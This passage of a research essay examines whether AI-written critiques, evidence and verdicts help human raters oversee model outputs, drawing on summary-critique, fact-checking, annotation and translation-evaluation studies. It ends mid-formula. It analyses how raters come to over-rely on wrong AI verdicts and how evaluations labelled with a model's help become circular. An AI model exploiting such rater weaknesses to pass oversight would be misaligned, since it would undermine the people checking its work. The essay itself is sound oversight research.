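Raters found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries with help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues read the lower ratings as a sign that the extra critiques changed how raters judged quality.

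A rule from an earlier stage of the project helps to explain the fall. When the researchers collected training data, they did not let raters give a mark below 7 without writing a critique. If the same rule applied in this experiment, every summary without a critique got a 7, and the average mark for the others follows:

unassisted: (5.6 − 0.46 × 7) / 0.54 ≈ 4.4

assisted: (4.9 − 0.22 × 7) / 0.78 ≈ 4.3

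On this assumption, raters who found a flaw gave about equally low marks in both groups. Assisted raters found flaws in 24 more summaries per hundred, and these summaries accounted for nearly all of the drop in marks. Whether the lower marks were more accurate therefore depends mostly on whether those summaries had flaws that mattered.

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues say the experiment verified that assistance gives better labels of whether a summary has flaws. That claim is fair for the misleading summaries. But nobody knew how many of the model's own summaries were flawed, so the experiment could not show whether 78% or 54% was closer to the true rate.

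Raters can also give lower marks because one flaw worsens their overall impression of an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check answers for ten types of error. Some answers had been written for a different request, which made them irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The workers still marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people first form a general opinion of an answer, which then affects how they judge each type of error. A list of eight complaints might similarly lower raters' opinion of a good summary and lead them to mark errors it doesn't contain.

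A reward model learns from the differences between scores, so critiques that make raters harsher help it only if they also widen the gap between good and bad summaries. Suppose critiques lower an honest summary's score from 6 to 5 and a misleading one's from 5 to 4. The honest summary still leads by one point, so the reward model learns the same thing as before. If both scores drop to 4, the critiques have erased a difference that raters could see without them. Saunders and colleagues released the raters' scores, and each question had both an honest and a misleading summary, so another researcher could check whether the gap widened.

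### The experiment the team dropped

The team did try to measure accuracy in its first attempt at an experiment, in which raters chose the better of two summaries. There was no answer key, so the researchers used the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as the reference label. They hoped to show that a single rater with critiques would match that verdict more often than one without them.

Raters worked faster with critiques. They also became more accurate by a statistically significant margin when people had written the critiques, but the gain from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The team discontinued the experiment, which needed much more labeling than the later one in which raters listed flaws. The paper describes it in two short paragraphs without giving the size of either gain, and OpenAI's announcement reports only the flaws found. The heavy labeling fits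 a former colleague's view, given on the Alignment Forum, that effects this small take a huge amount of human time to measure.

In the 2022 study's only direct test of accuracy, human-written critiques improved raters' judgements. The result for model-written critiques, the study's main subject, was inconclusive because the gain was within the noise and the team collected too few judgements to tell whether it was real.

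The simplest explanation for the difference is that the model's critiques were worse. In a separate test, raters judged them helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people. One randomly chosen example concerns a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. After the software removed duplicates, five critiques remained. All five were about the misspelled word "principals", and two of them proposed the wrong correction. None would help a rater tell which of two summaries described Pompeo's reasons correctly.

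Human-written critiques also gave the rater the benefit of a second person's reading, which has little to do with how well the critiques were written. If the critique writers came from the same pool as the five reference raters, they probably noticed much the same things. Their critiques would then have moved the assisted rater towards the panel's verdict, whether or not it was right. Part of the measured gain in accuracy may therefore have been only closer agreement with the panel.

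Critique models have improved a great deal since then. When McAleese and colleagues had people compare human and model critiques of code that contained naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's critique in 63% of cases. That result measures which critiques people preferred, not whether the critiques helped anyone judge the code more accurately.

### How a fallible panel shrinks a gain

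The case for using a panel of five goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than half, and that the voters' errors are independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and adding voters makes it more reliable.

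Suppose each rater picks the better of two summaries 75% of the time. This is a realistic figure for judging long texts. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, put factual errors into one of two long answers and asked three people which answer was better. When they did not call it a tie, they picked the right one 76.83% of the time. A majority of five raters who are each right 75% of the time is right whenever five, four or three of them are:

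0.237 + 0.396 + 0.264 ≈ 0.90

Now let the researchers score a sixth rater against this panel. The rater gets credit for agreeing with the panel, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. If the rater's true accuracy is a and the panel's is r,

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

| True accuracy of the rater | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75% (unassisted) | 70% |
| 80% (assisted) | 74% |
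| 100% | 90% |

A true gain of five points is measured as about four, and even a perfect rater appears to make mistakes. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older one. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, they assume the older test is always right, so they count every disagreement as an error by the new one.

The smaller gain is harder to distinguish from chance, and the design is expensive. Each pair of summaries needs at least seven judgements: five from the panel, one from an assisted rater and one from an unassisted rater. Taking the unassisted rater from the panel would save money but bias the comparison, because a panel member's own vote helps to decide the majority. A member who is right 75% of the time agrees with the majority 78% of the time, and so would appear more accurate than an assisted outsider who is right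 80% of the time but agrees with it 74% of the time.

Agreement between raters is also different from accuracy. The raters in the 2022 study agreed on about 75% of comparisons. If two raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, their accuracy a satisfies

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

which gives a ≈ 0.85. On that reading, the 2022 raters were better than the ones in the example above, and a panel of five would be right about 97% of the time. But raters also agree when they make the same mistake, in which case their accuracy could be much lower than 85%. And when they disagree only about taste, neither of them is wrong.

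*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which also had people compare summaries, offers some evidence on how much voting and discussion can help. Taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of summaries, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion evidently resolved many of their disagreements, but it may have done so either by correcting an oversight or simply by letting one researcher persuade the other.

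### When the panel shares a blind spot

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that secret votes are not statistically independent if they have common causes, such as shared evidence or shared ways of thinking. Raters of summaries read the same passage and follow the same instructions, so they may all miss the same detail buried on the fourth page.

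Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested university graduates on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On Chinese reading comprehension, individuals were right 72% of the time and votes among five people were right 80% of the time. If errors were independent and the questions equally difficult, the votes would have been right at least 86% of the time. The shortfall could be due to chance, since the test had only 64 questions, and votes on the other four tests reached the corresponding minimum.

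Hosking and colleagues found clearer evidence that raters can share a bias. They had models write some answers in an authoritative tone and others in a cautious one, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful labels. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors and too few places where an answer misrepresented the material it was given. They missed more of both in the authoritative answers. Combining several workers' judgements of each answer did not remove the bias.

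A hypothetical set of 100 summary pairs shows how a blind spot affects the measurement. In 10 pairs, the worse summary contains a confident false statement that makes it look better, and no unassisted rater notices, so the panel gets all 10 wrong. On the other 90, unassisted raters are right 75% of the time, as before. Critiques reveal the false statement to the assisted rater in all 10 cases and raise that rater's accuracy on the other 90 to 80%.

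| | Unassisted rater | Assisted rater |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 67.5% | 82% |
| Measured against the panel | 73% | 66% |

The critiques have made the rater much better, but the rater's measured accuracy falls by about seven points. On the 10 difficult pairs, the unassisted rater repeats the panel's mistake and is marked correct, while the assisted rater avoids it and is marked wrong. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the general pattern: a judge's measured accuracy is usually too low when errors in the reference are independent of the judge's, and too high when the two are strongly correlated.

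Adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate if each rater has only a 40% chance of being right about a deceptive pair. The majority of a panel of five would be right 32% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel would be right even less often.

If errors in this task come mostly from occasional carelessness, as Saunders and colleagues suggest they may, a panel is a reasonable reference. But majority voting is then a simple alternative to critiques. Three unassisted raters who are each right 75% of the time reach 84% by majority vote, which beats the single assisted rater's 80%, though at three times the labor. Critiques have the most to offer where raters share a blind spot, but measuring accuracy against a panel of unassisted raters then counts the improvement as error.

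### Good critiques and misleading ones

When an assisted rater rejects a summary that the panel liked, the rater may have seen a flaw that the panel missed or believed a false complaint. Both cases leave the same record of a low mark, a plausible critique and a disagreement with the panel. This ambiguity led Saunders and colleagues to use summaries with known flaws.

Their random samples include a summary of the measures that Los Angeles took against the coronavirus. One critique said that the last sentence was irrelevant, and another said that the Navy ship Mercy was irrelevant. A rater accepted the first and rejected the second. Both were easy to judge from the summary alone, because the last sentence was about hate crimes and the Mercy was a medical ship receiving patients. A third critique said that the article never claimed the ship was being used to move people away from coronavirus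 hotspots. The rater accepted this too, but nobody can judge it without reading the article. It would have sounded just as convincing if it were false, so a second rater who checks only whether a critique sounds reasonable adds little protection.

Saunders and colleagues ran a related test on their models, without human judges. They tested whether a model could pick out the misleading summary in a pair by scoring its best critique of each summary for helpfulness. This worked less well than the model's direct estimate of whether each summary had any flaws, however many critiques it could choose from. They think the helpfulness score may favor nit-picks over severe flaws, so a good summary with a misspelled word could attract a higher-scoring critique than a misleading summary with a subtle error.

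Researchers can tell whether a critique corrected or misled a rater only if they have reference labels that do not depend on what unassisted raters notice. They can get such labels by planting flaws in the text or by using factual questions whose answers have already been checked.

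## Fact-checking AI answers when the right label is known

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested raters on factual sentences that trained fact-checkers had already judged, which let the researchers mark every rating right or wrong. They also varied what an AI assistant showed the rater, from search results alone to a full argument with a verdict.

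The 1,918 sentences each came from a longer answer that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to a real user in late 2023 or early 2024. Raters could read the user's prompt and the whole answer but judged only one marked sentence. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, the answer cites phosphorus and nitrogen as the cause, and the marked sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people from a pool trained in fact-checking labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

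The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. All could search the web, including those without the assistant.

### From search results to verdicts

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, kept the outputs that followed the required format (33 on average), and took the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of those outputs that agree:

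confidence = outputs with the majority verdict / all valid outputs

If 20 of 33 valid outputs call a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 20/33, or about 0.61.

The researchers could show raters any part of this material. The table uses their sample fact-check of a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries.

| Kind of help | What the rater sees | How it differs from a critique |
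|---|---|---|
| Search results | The search queries, with a snippet from each web page | Makes no claim about the sentence |
| Evidence | Selected quotations, such as one giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg | Makes no claim about the sentence, though the selection may favor one side |
| Reasoning | An explanation for each claim, citing the quotations | Argues about the sentence, but may defend it |
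| Verdict | "Accurate" | Judges the whole sentence without naming a flaw |
| Confidence | "High (95%)" | Describes the assistant's verdict, not the sentence |

The assistant's reasoning is most like a critique when it concludes that a sentence is inaccurate. But unlike the 2022 critic, which had to object to every summary, this assistant could also find nothing wrong. Raters also had to choose a rating themselves, whatever help they saw, and could not adopt a ready-made critique with a click.

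The strawberry example shows why evidence and reasoning can affect a rater differently. In one quotation, fresh strawberries contain 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, and in another they contain 58.8 mg. In its reasoning, the assistant uses the higher figure to conclude that strawberries are a good source. At 5 mg, 100 g of strawberries would supply only an eighth of an adult's daily need. The verdict may well be right, but a rater who sees only the quotations has to deal with the disagreement, which is easy to miss when the reasoning is shown.

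### Leaving the hard cases to people

The AI's verdict matched the reference label on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Individual raters without help reached 75.1% in the first wave of the experiment, which involved 475 people. Majority votes among several raters reached 80.6% according to the main text but 84.7% according to an appendix, both below the AI's accuracy.

The researchers then looked for sentences on which people did better. They accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote for the rest. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, so accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain comes to about 30 sentences:

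280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would be on new ones. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting the threshold. The general finding is more reliable than the exact figure, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

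The 280 sentences are also a hard test of assistance because the AI's knowledge was weakest on them and the raters were already more accurate than the AI.

### A small gain from evidence

In the second wave, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated the harder sentences. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different version of the assistant's output. On the 280 sentences, unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for raters who saw search results alone, 69.8% for those who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict, and 73.3% for those who saw search results and evidence.

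Another group saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, as in a single-round debate. This group scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, and this format gave raters about twice as much text as the next longest format.

The caption of the researchers' chart gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but their appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%. Only the lower figure fits their breakdown of the results, in which unassisted raters scored 71.3% where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong:

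0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 ≈ 67.4

So the gain from evidence was about six points, rather than four.

It was the only gain over the unassisted group that reached statistical significance, with p = .023. This means that if evidence made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group, which gave chance nine opportunities. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons:

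9 × .023 ≈ .21

This is well above the usual threshold of .05. Bonferroni's method is strict when all the comparisons share one control group, as they did here. Dunnett's test is designed for that situation, but it would require a test statistic of about 2.7, and the statistic for evidence was 2.27, so the gain is not significant under either correction. No correction would be needed if the researchers had singled out evidence in advance, but they describe several competing expectations, including that help might make raters worse.

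They also ran a partial replication with new raters, who would earn a bonus of an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Raters with evidence scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that was not significant (p = .348). Together, the two experiments suggest a gain of around four or five points, but the true effect could be much smaller.

Every kind of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them the most. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the search results, since these did not affect accuracy, but also that they may have read them carefully, since they took so long. Both observations would fit if raters read the results at length but learned little from them.

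### When the assistant was wrong

The researchers separated the roughly 169 sentences on which the AI's verdict was right from the 111 on which it was wrong, because an average over all 280 can hide opposite effects. Over-reliance can occur only on the 111, while under-reliance, which means still answering wrongly when the AI is right, can occur only on the 169.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
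|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (derived) |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row. Reasoning with a verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. Raters with this help often gave up a correct answer they would have reached alone.

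The harm is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. When raters saw a verdict with reasoning, the drop on sentences the AI got wrong had a p-value below .001, with or without the confidence score, so it would remain significant after correction for nine comparisons. The drop was only just significant when raters saw a verdict and confidence score without reasoning (p = .042). With a verdict alone, the drop was not significant, but it was close enough that the experiment cannot show that a bare verdict is safer.

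Raters were slightly more accurate with evidence than without assistance on the sentences the AI got wrong, but the difference was not significant. With only 111 such sentences, the experiment could not rule out a loss of about five points in accuracy, judging by the margins of error for other kinds of help.

The definition of over-reliance is also awkward for raters who saw only evidence, because they never saw the verdict they were supposedly relying on too much or too little. The quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and say that checking each piece of information, rather than only the final verdict, would give a better measure.

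Which help is best depends on how often the assistant is right. If r is that share, the table gives these changes in accuracy compared with no help, in percentage points:

reasoning and verdict: 14.7 × r − 16.5 × (1 − r)

evidence: 8.0 × r + 2.5 × (1 − r)

Evidence is better when r is below about 0.74, and reasoning with a verdict is better above that. This assumes that raters respond the same way to easier sentences, which may not be true. However, the researchers did see some fuller forms of help overtake evidence at higher confidence.

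Verdicts are still not a good choice for easy cases. The AI was correct on 87.7% of the full set. At that rate, raters who see its reasoning and verdicts would be about 81% accurate according to the formula, so they would do better to accept every verdict. Raters can improve on the AI's accuracy only by correcting its mistakes, and its verdicts mislead them most when it is wrong.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, where they scored 67.1% with it and 61.4% without it. But raters given the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

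### Evidence and explanations in other experiments

The contrast between evidence and explanations had appeared two years earlier. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims, half true and half false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and their verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows the workers' accuracy by what they saw and whether the standard explanation was right.

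| What workers saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Workers scored 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They needed about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, workers were less accurate than if they had guessed. An experiment that recorded only overall accuracy and time would have missed this and favored explanations.

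Showing workers arguments for both sides removed that harm, but also much of the benefit where the standard explanation was right. One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The model correctly gave his rank as fifth when it argued against the claim, but gave it as third when it argued for the claim, and some workers believed the false figure. Similarly, the debate format in the DeepMind study caused no measurable over-reliance but did not help raters where the AI was right.

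The gain from passages in this experiment is large partly because workers without help saw only the claim and had to guess or remember. DeepMind's unassisted raters could search the web, so that comparison is a better test of whether an assistant adds anything to what raters can find for themselves. Si and colleagues also had only 16 people in each group.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger in a larger experiment. They asked 162 people to mark answers about three news articles as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and the last had a model's explanation.

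People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. Their overall accuracy was 80.8%, not significantly below the 85.7% of people with the full article. The reason is that they accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for many missed errors. If d is the share of wrong answers that people caught, the acceptance and accuracy rates are related by

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × (1 − 2d)

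People with explanations caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% for those with the full article and about 81% for those with retrieved paragraphs.

The design made over-reliance likely. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it and explain whether it was correct. Sometimes the model criticized a wrong answer anyway. The result mainly shows over-reliance among people who mistook a one-sided defense for an independent check. Critiques cover only an answer's faults, so raters who make a similar mistake could reject too many good answers.

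Sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers even when raters also see the model's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a model. Explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

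*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It let 208 people open the source documents behind an AI's fact-check with one click, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's wrong predictions 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone saw the verdict and a confidence score, so the experiment could not test whether the verdict itself misled people. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, whereas DeepMind's raters could say they were unable to judge a sentence but were asked to avoid this, and the researchers counted it as an error.

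### Assistance or practice

The DeepMind researchers got their strongest result by combining routing with assistance. After the second wave, they collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence. When these raters' majority votes replaced the AI's verdicts on the 280 hardest sentences, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unassisted raters (p = .001).

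But the unassisted votes came from the first wave, and the assisted votes came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task. A third wave allows a fairer comparison because its assisted and unassisted raters worked at about the same stage. The routed figures below use majority votes.

| Stage | Help | Individual accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on the full set with routing |
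|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | None | not reported | 89.3% |
| Second wave | None | 67.3% | not reported |
| Second wave | Evidence | 73.3% | not reported |
| Follow-up | Evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Third wave | None | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third wave | Evidence | no significant difference from none | 90.5% |

Between the first and third waves, accuracy with routing rose by one point without assistance. Within the third wave, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. At least half of the two-point rise could therefore have happened without assistance. The rest may have several causes, including panel size, because the follow-up had more ratings per sentence than the third wave and larger panels usually vote more accurately. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high accuracy in the follow-up.

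Raters also worked more slowly in the follow-up, completing about 15 ratings an hour, down from about 25 in the first wave. Some of the extra time came from the assistance itself and some from the sentences, which were harder than the full set used in the first wave. The comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% doesn't separate the effect of assistance from the effects of experience and time spent. That would require a group of equally experienced raters working without assistance at the same time.

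Individual unassisted raters scored 75.1% on the full set in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. Practice is the likely explanation, and some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the researchers compared the pool at different times rather than following individuals, so weaker raters may have dropped out. Raters may also have become more careful rather than more skilled.

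Once raters were this good, evidence gave them no significant advantage. They may have learned to find the same sources themselves. The fullest form of help, with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, now lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). This drop would still be significant after correcting for the three kinds of help tested in that wave. The same help without the confidence score had no significant effect.

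Practice with an assistant does not always improve people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news headlines and images over a month. In each session they discussed some items with a chatbot, then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy was 15.3% lower than at the start.

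The chatbot was designed to persuade people who had judged an item wrongly. The researchers had already removed the items it misjudged, so participants had little reason to check what it told them. DeepMind's raters worked with a fallible assistant that warned them about possible errors, though some had no assistant. These differences might explain why one group got better and the other got worse, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

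### What single-sentence labels leave out

The reference labels are better than a vote among ordinary raters, but three trained people can still agree on a mistake, most likely on the hard sentences that the AI was unsure about. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts with PhD-level training on more complex material, claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The experts knew that some claims were hidden tests, and they were right on only 60.8% of those. Sentences from everyday chatbot answers should be much easier to label, and the DeepMind researchers reviewed some of their labels and found them very accurate.

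Even a few wrong labels would affect the measurement of over-reliance. If one in twenty of the 280 sentences were mislabeled at random, the AI would be right on about nine of the 111 sentences where the labels mark it as wrong. A rater who followed the AI on those nine would wrongly count as over-relying on it.

Jain and colleagues labeled single sentences because good labels were easier to collect for them than for whole answers. Sentence labels don't capture problems that only appear in the answer as a whole. The sentence about fertilizers and algae is accurate even if the answer omits another common reason why lakes turn green, contradicts the sentence later, or surrounds it with irrelevant detail. In the 2022 experiment on summaries, by contrast, most of the critic's critiques were about omissions.

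The researchers marked the sentence to check, so even unassisted raters knew where to look. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well critiques direct attention to one claim among many.

The study by Irons and colleagues suggests how the results might change for longer answers. For short facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with the full article, retrieved paragraphs or an explanation. For lists and summaries, they were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. They were also less accurate with retrieved paragraphs than with the full article, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

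## How suggestions steer raters

Jain and colleagues could measure over-reliance on wrong verdicts because every sentence in their experiment had a reference label. Many judgements about an answer have no such label. Careful readers can disagree about whether a summary's tone suits its subject, or whether a missing detail matters. A suggestion about such a question may change what raters decide even though nobody can prove it wrong. One form of this influence is anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first answer one sees.

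### Labels with no right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much suggestions influence raters on a task where people often disagree. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. The 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations of quotes from community discussions, most of them about health and vaccines in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each New York quote, workers chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

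One group worked without help. The other three saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list described as coming from AI, and one as options already highlighted in the form.

Workers took 66 to 79 seconds per annotation with suggestions and 54 without, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Part of the increase may be because assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed about as many comprehension checks as unassisted workers. Those checks used quotes on which nearly everyone agreed, so they could detect inattention but not a subtler loss of judgement.

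The labels themselves changed a great deal. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three ways of presenting the suggestions, so telling workers that an AI had made them evidently mattered little. The shift was large enough to change what an analyst would conclude about the community. Without suggestions, workers found only four quotes from people who said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest personal motive. With a plain list of suggestions, workers found 19, and data tied for second most common.

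GPT-4's suggestions may have persuaded workers to accept doubtful labels or reminded them of good ones they would have overlooked among 20 options. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows which labels were right.

Some raters who move towards a model's answer may be correcting their own mistakes. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human judges decide whether the sources cited in long AI-written answers supported each sentence fully, partly or not at all. The judges matched GPT-4o's verdict 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they saw it first, though the two sets of judgements covered different topics. An independent judge re-examined 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges.

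### Scoring a model on labels it has influenced

The shift, whatever its cause, is a problem when researchers use the labels to evaluate the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of the model's labels that the human majority also chose) with recall (the share of the majority's labels that the model found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

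A score of 1 means the two sets of labels are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. The largest gain for any label was from 0.20 to 0.76, for quotes about the health education and support that community organizations provided.

The label for decisions based on data shows how this happens. GPT-4's score on it rose from 0.36 to 0.81. Working backwards from the scores and the number of quotes, GPT-4 must have given this label to 18 quotes:

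unassisted: precision 4/18, recall 4/4, F1 ≈ 0.36

assisted: precision 15/18, recall 15/19, F1 ≈ 0.81

GPT-4's 18 labels were the same in both calculations. Only the answer key changed, and GPT-4 had helped to write the second one.

The same circularity would affect a critic if developers tested it against ratings from people who had read its critiques. If the critic treated every missing detail as serious, and raters came to agree, its severity judgments would appear accurate. Adding more raters would not fix this if they all saw the same critiques.

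### Marking errors in translations

Suggestions may do less harm when they point to errors at a specific place in the text that a rater can check against a source. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested such suggestions on translations from English into German. Twenty-one professional translators, all native German speakers, judged 13 versions of 207 short passages. They marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. A tool based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors, and the translators could delete, change or add to these marks. The tool tended to mark too many errors, because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding a missed error.

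The time per error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but the time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Most of the apparent speed-up comes from dividing the time by more errors. Assisted translators ended up with 1.63 marks per passage, compared with 0.45 for unassisted ones, and the tool had supplied 1.51 before they began. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 errors gives about 129 seconds, so the researchers must have averaged the 71 in some other way.)

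Assisted translators also agreed with each other more, with the correlation between two translators' scores rising from 0.376 to 0.533, even though the tool suggested only errors and never a score. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to the translators seeing the same suggested errors, so greater agreement alone does not show that the scores improved. The assisted scores also correlated somewhat more closely with an earlier evaluation by professionals, which is better evidence of improvement.

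The researchers ran several checks for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Translators edited the marks as often at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually stop checking. When the tool found no errors in a passage, translators added none in 88% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the tool missed little, but translators who trusted an unmarked passage would have produced the same figure.

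A more informative check used passages that the researchers had corrupted without letting the tool mark the damage. One read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Assisted translators marked the corrupted words more often than unassisted ones (71% vs. 56%), but they were less likely to score the corrupted version below the original (76% vs. 86%).

Some circularity remained even with errors that people can locate. The assisted evaluation ranked a GPT-4 translation first, as did the GPT-4-based tool on its own. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards translations from the model underlying the tool and suggest using different models to translate and to mark errors.

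### Where critiques direct attention

Critiques of a long answer may also influence raters by determining which parts they examine. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, after a very small feasibility study with no control group. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique, without a score, of one paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Four researchers read the critique and rated the paper, and an experienced conference official made the final recommendation.

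The four ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that a detailed critique covers many issues but also influences which ones people attend to, and that sharing one critique may have drawn the ratings together. They did not measure attention, though, and the closer ratings could have other explanations. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, and two of the four new raters never opened the paper. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique, so the people who read that critique evidently weighed the same points differently, even if the critique determined which points they considered.

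Stronger evidence comes from code review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some developers worked alone, and others started from a review by ChatGPT, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the problems it raised, much as raters in the 2022 summary study submitted most of the critiques they used without editing them. They also tended to stay on the lines it had flagged. They commented on 371 different lines across 24 reviews, compared with 484 across the same number of reviews by developers who worked alone.

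ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, exactly the same as developers working alone. To see why this is surprising, let c be the share of flaws that the critic names, k the share of those that the rater reports, and s the share of the other flaws that the rater finds unaided:

share of flaws found = c × k + (1 − c) × s

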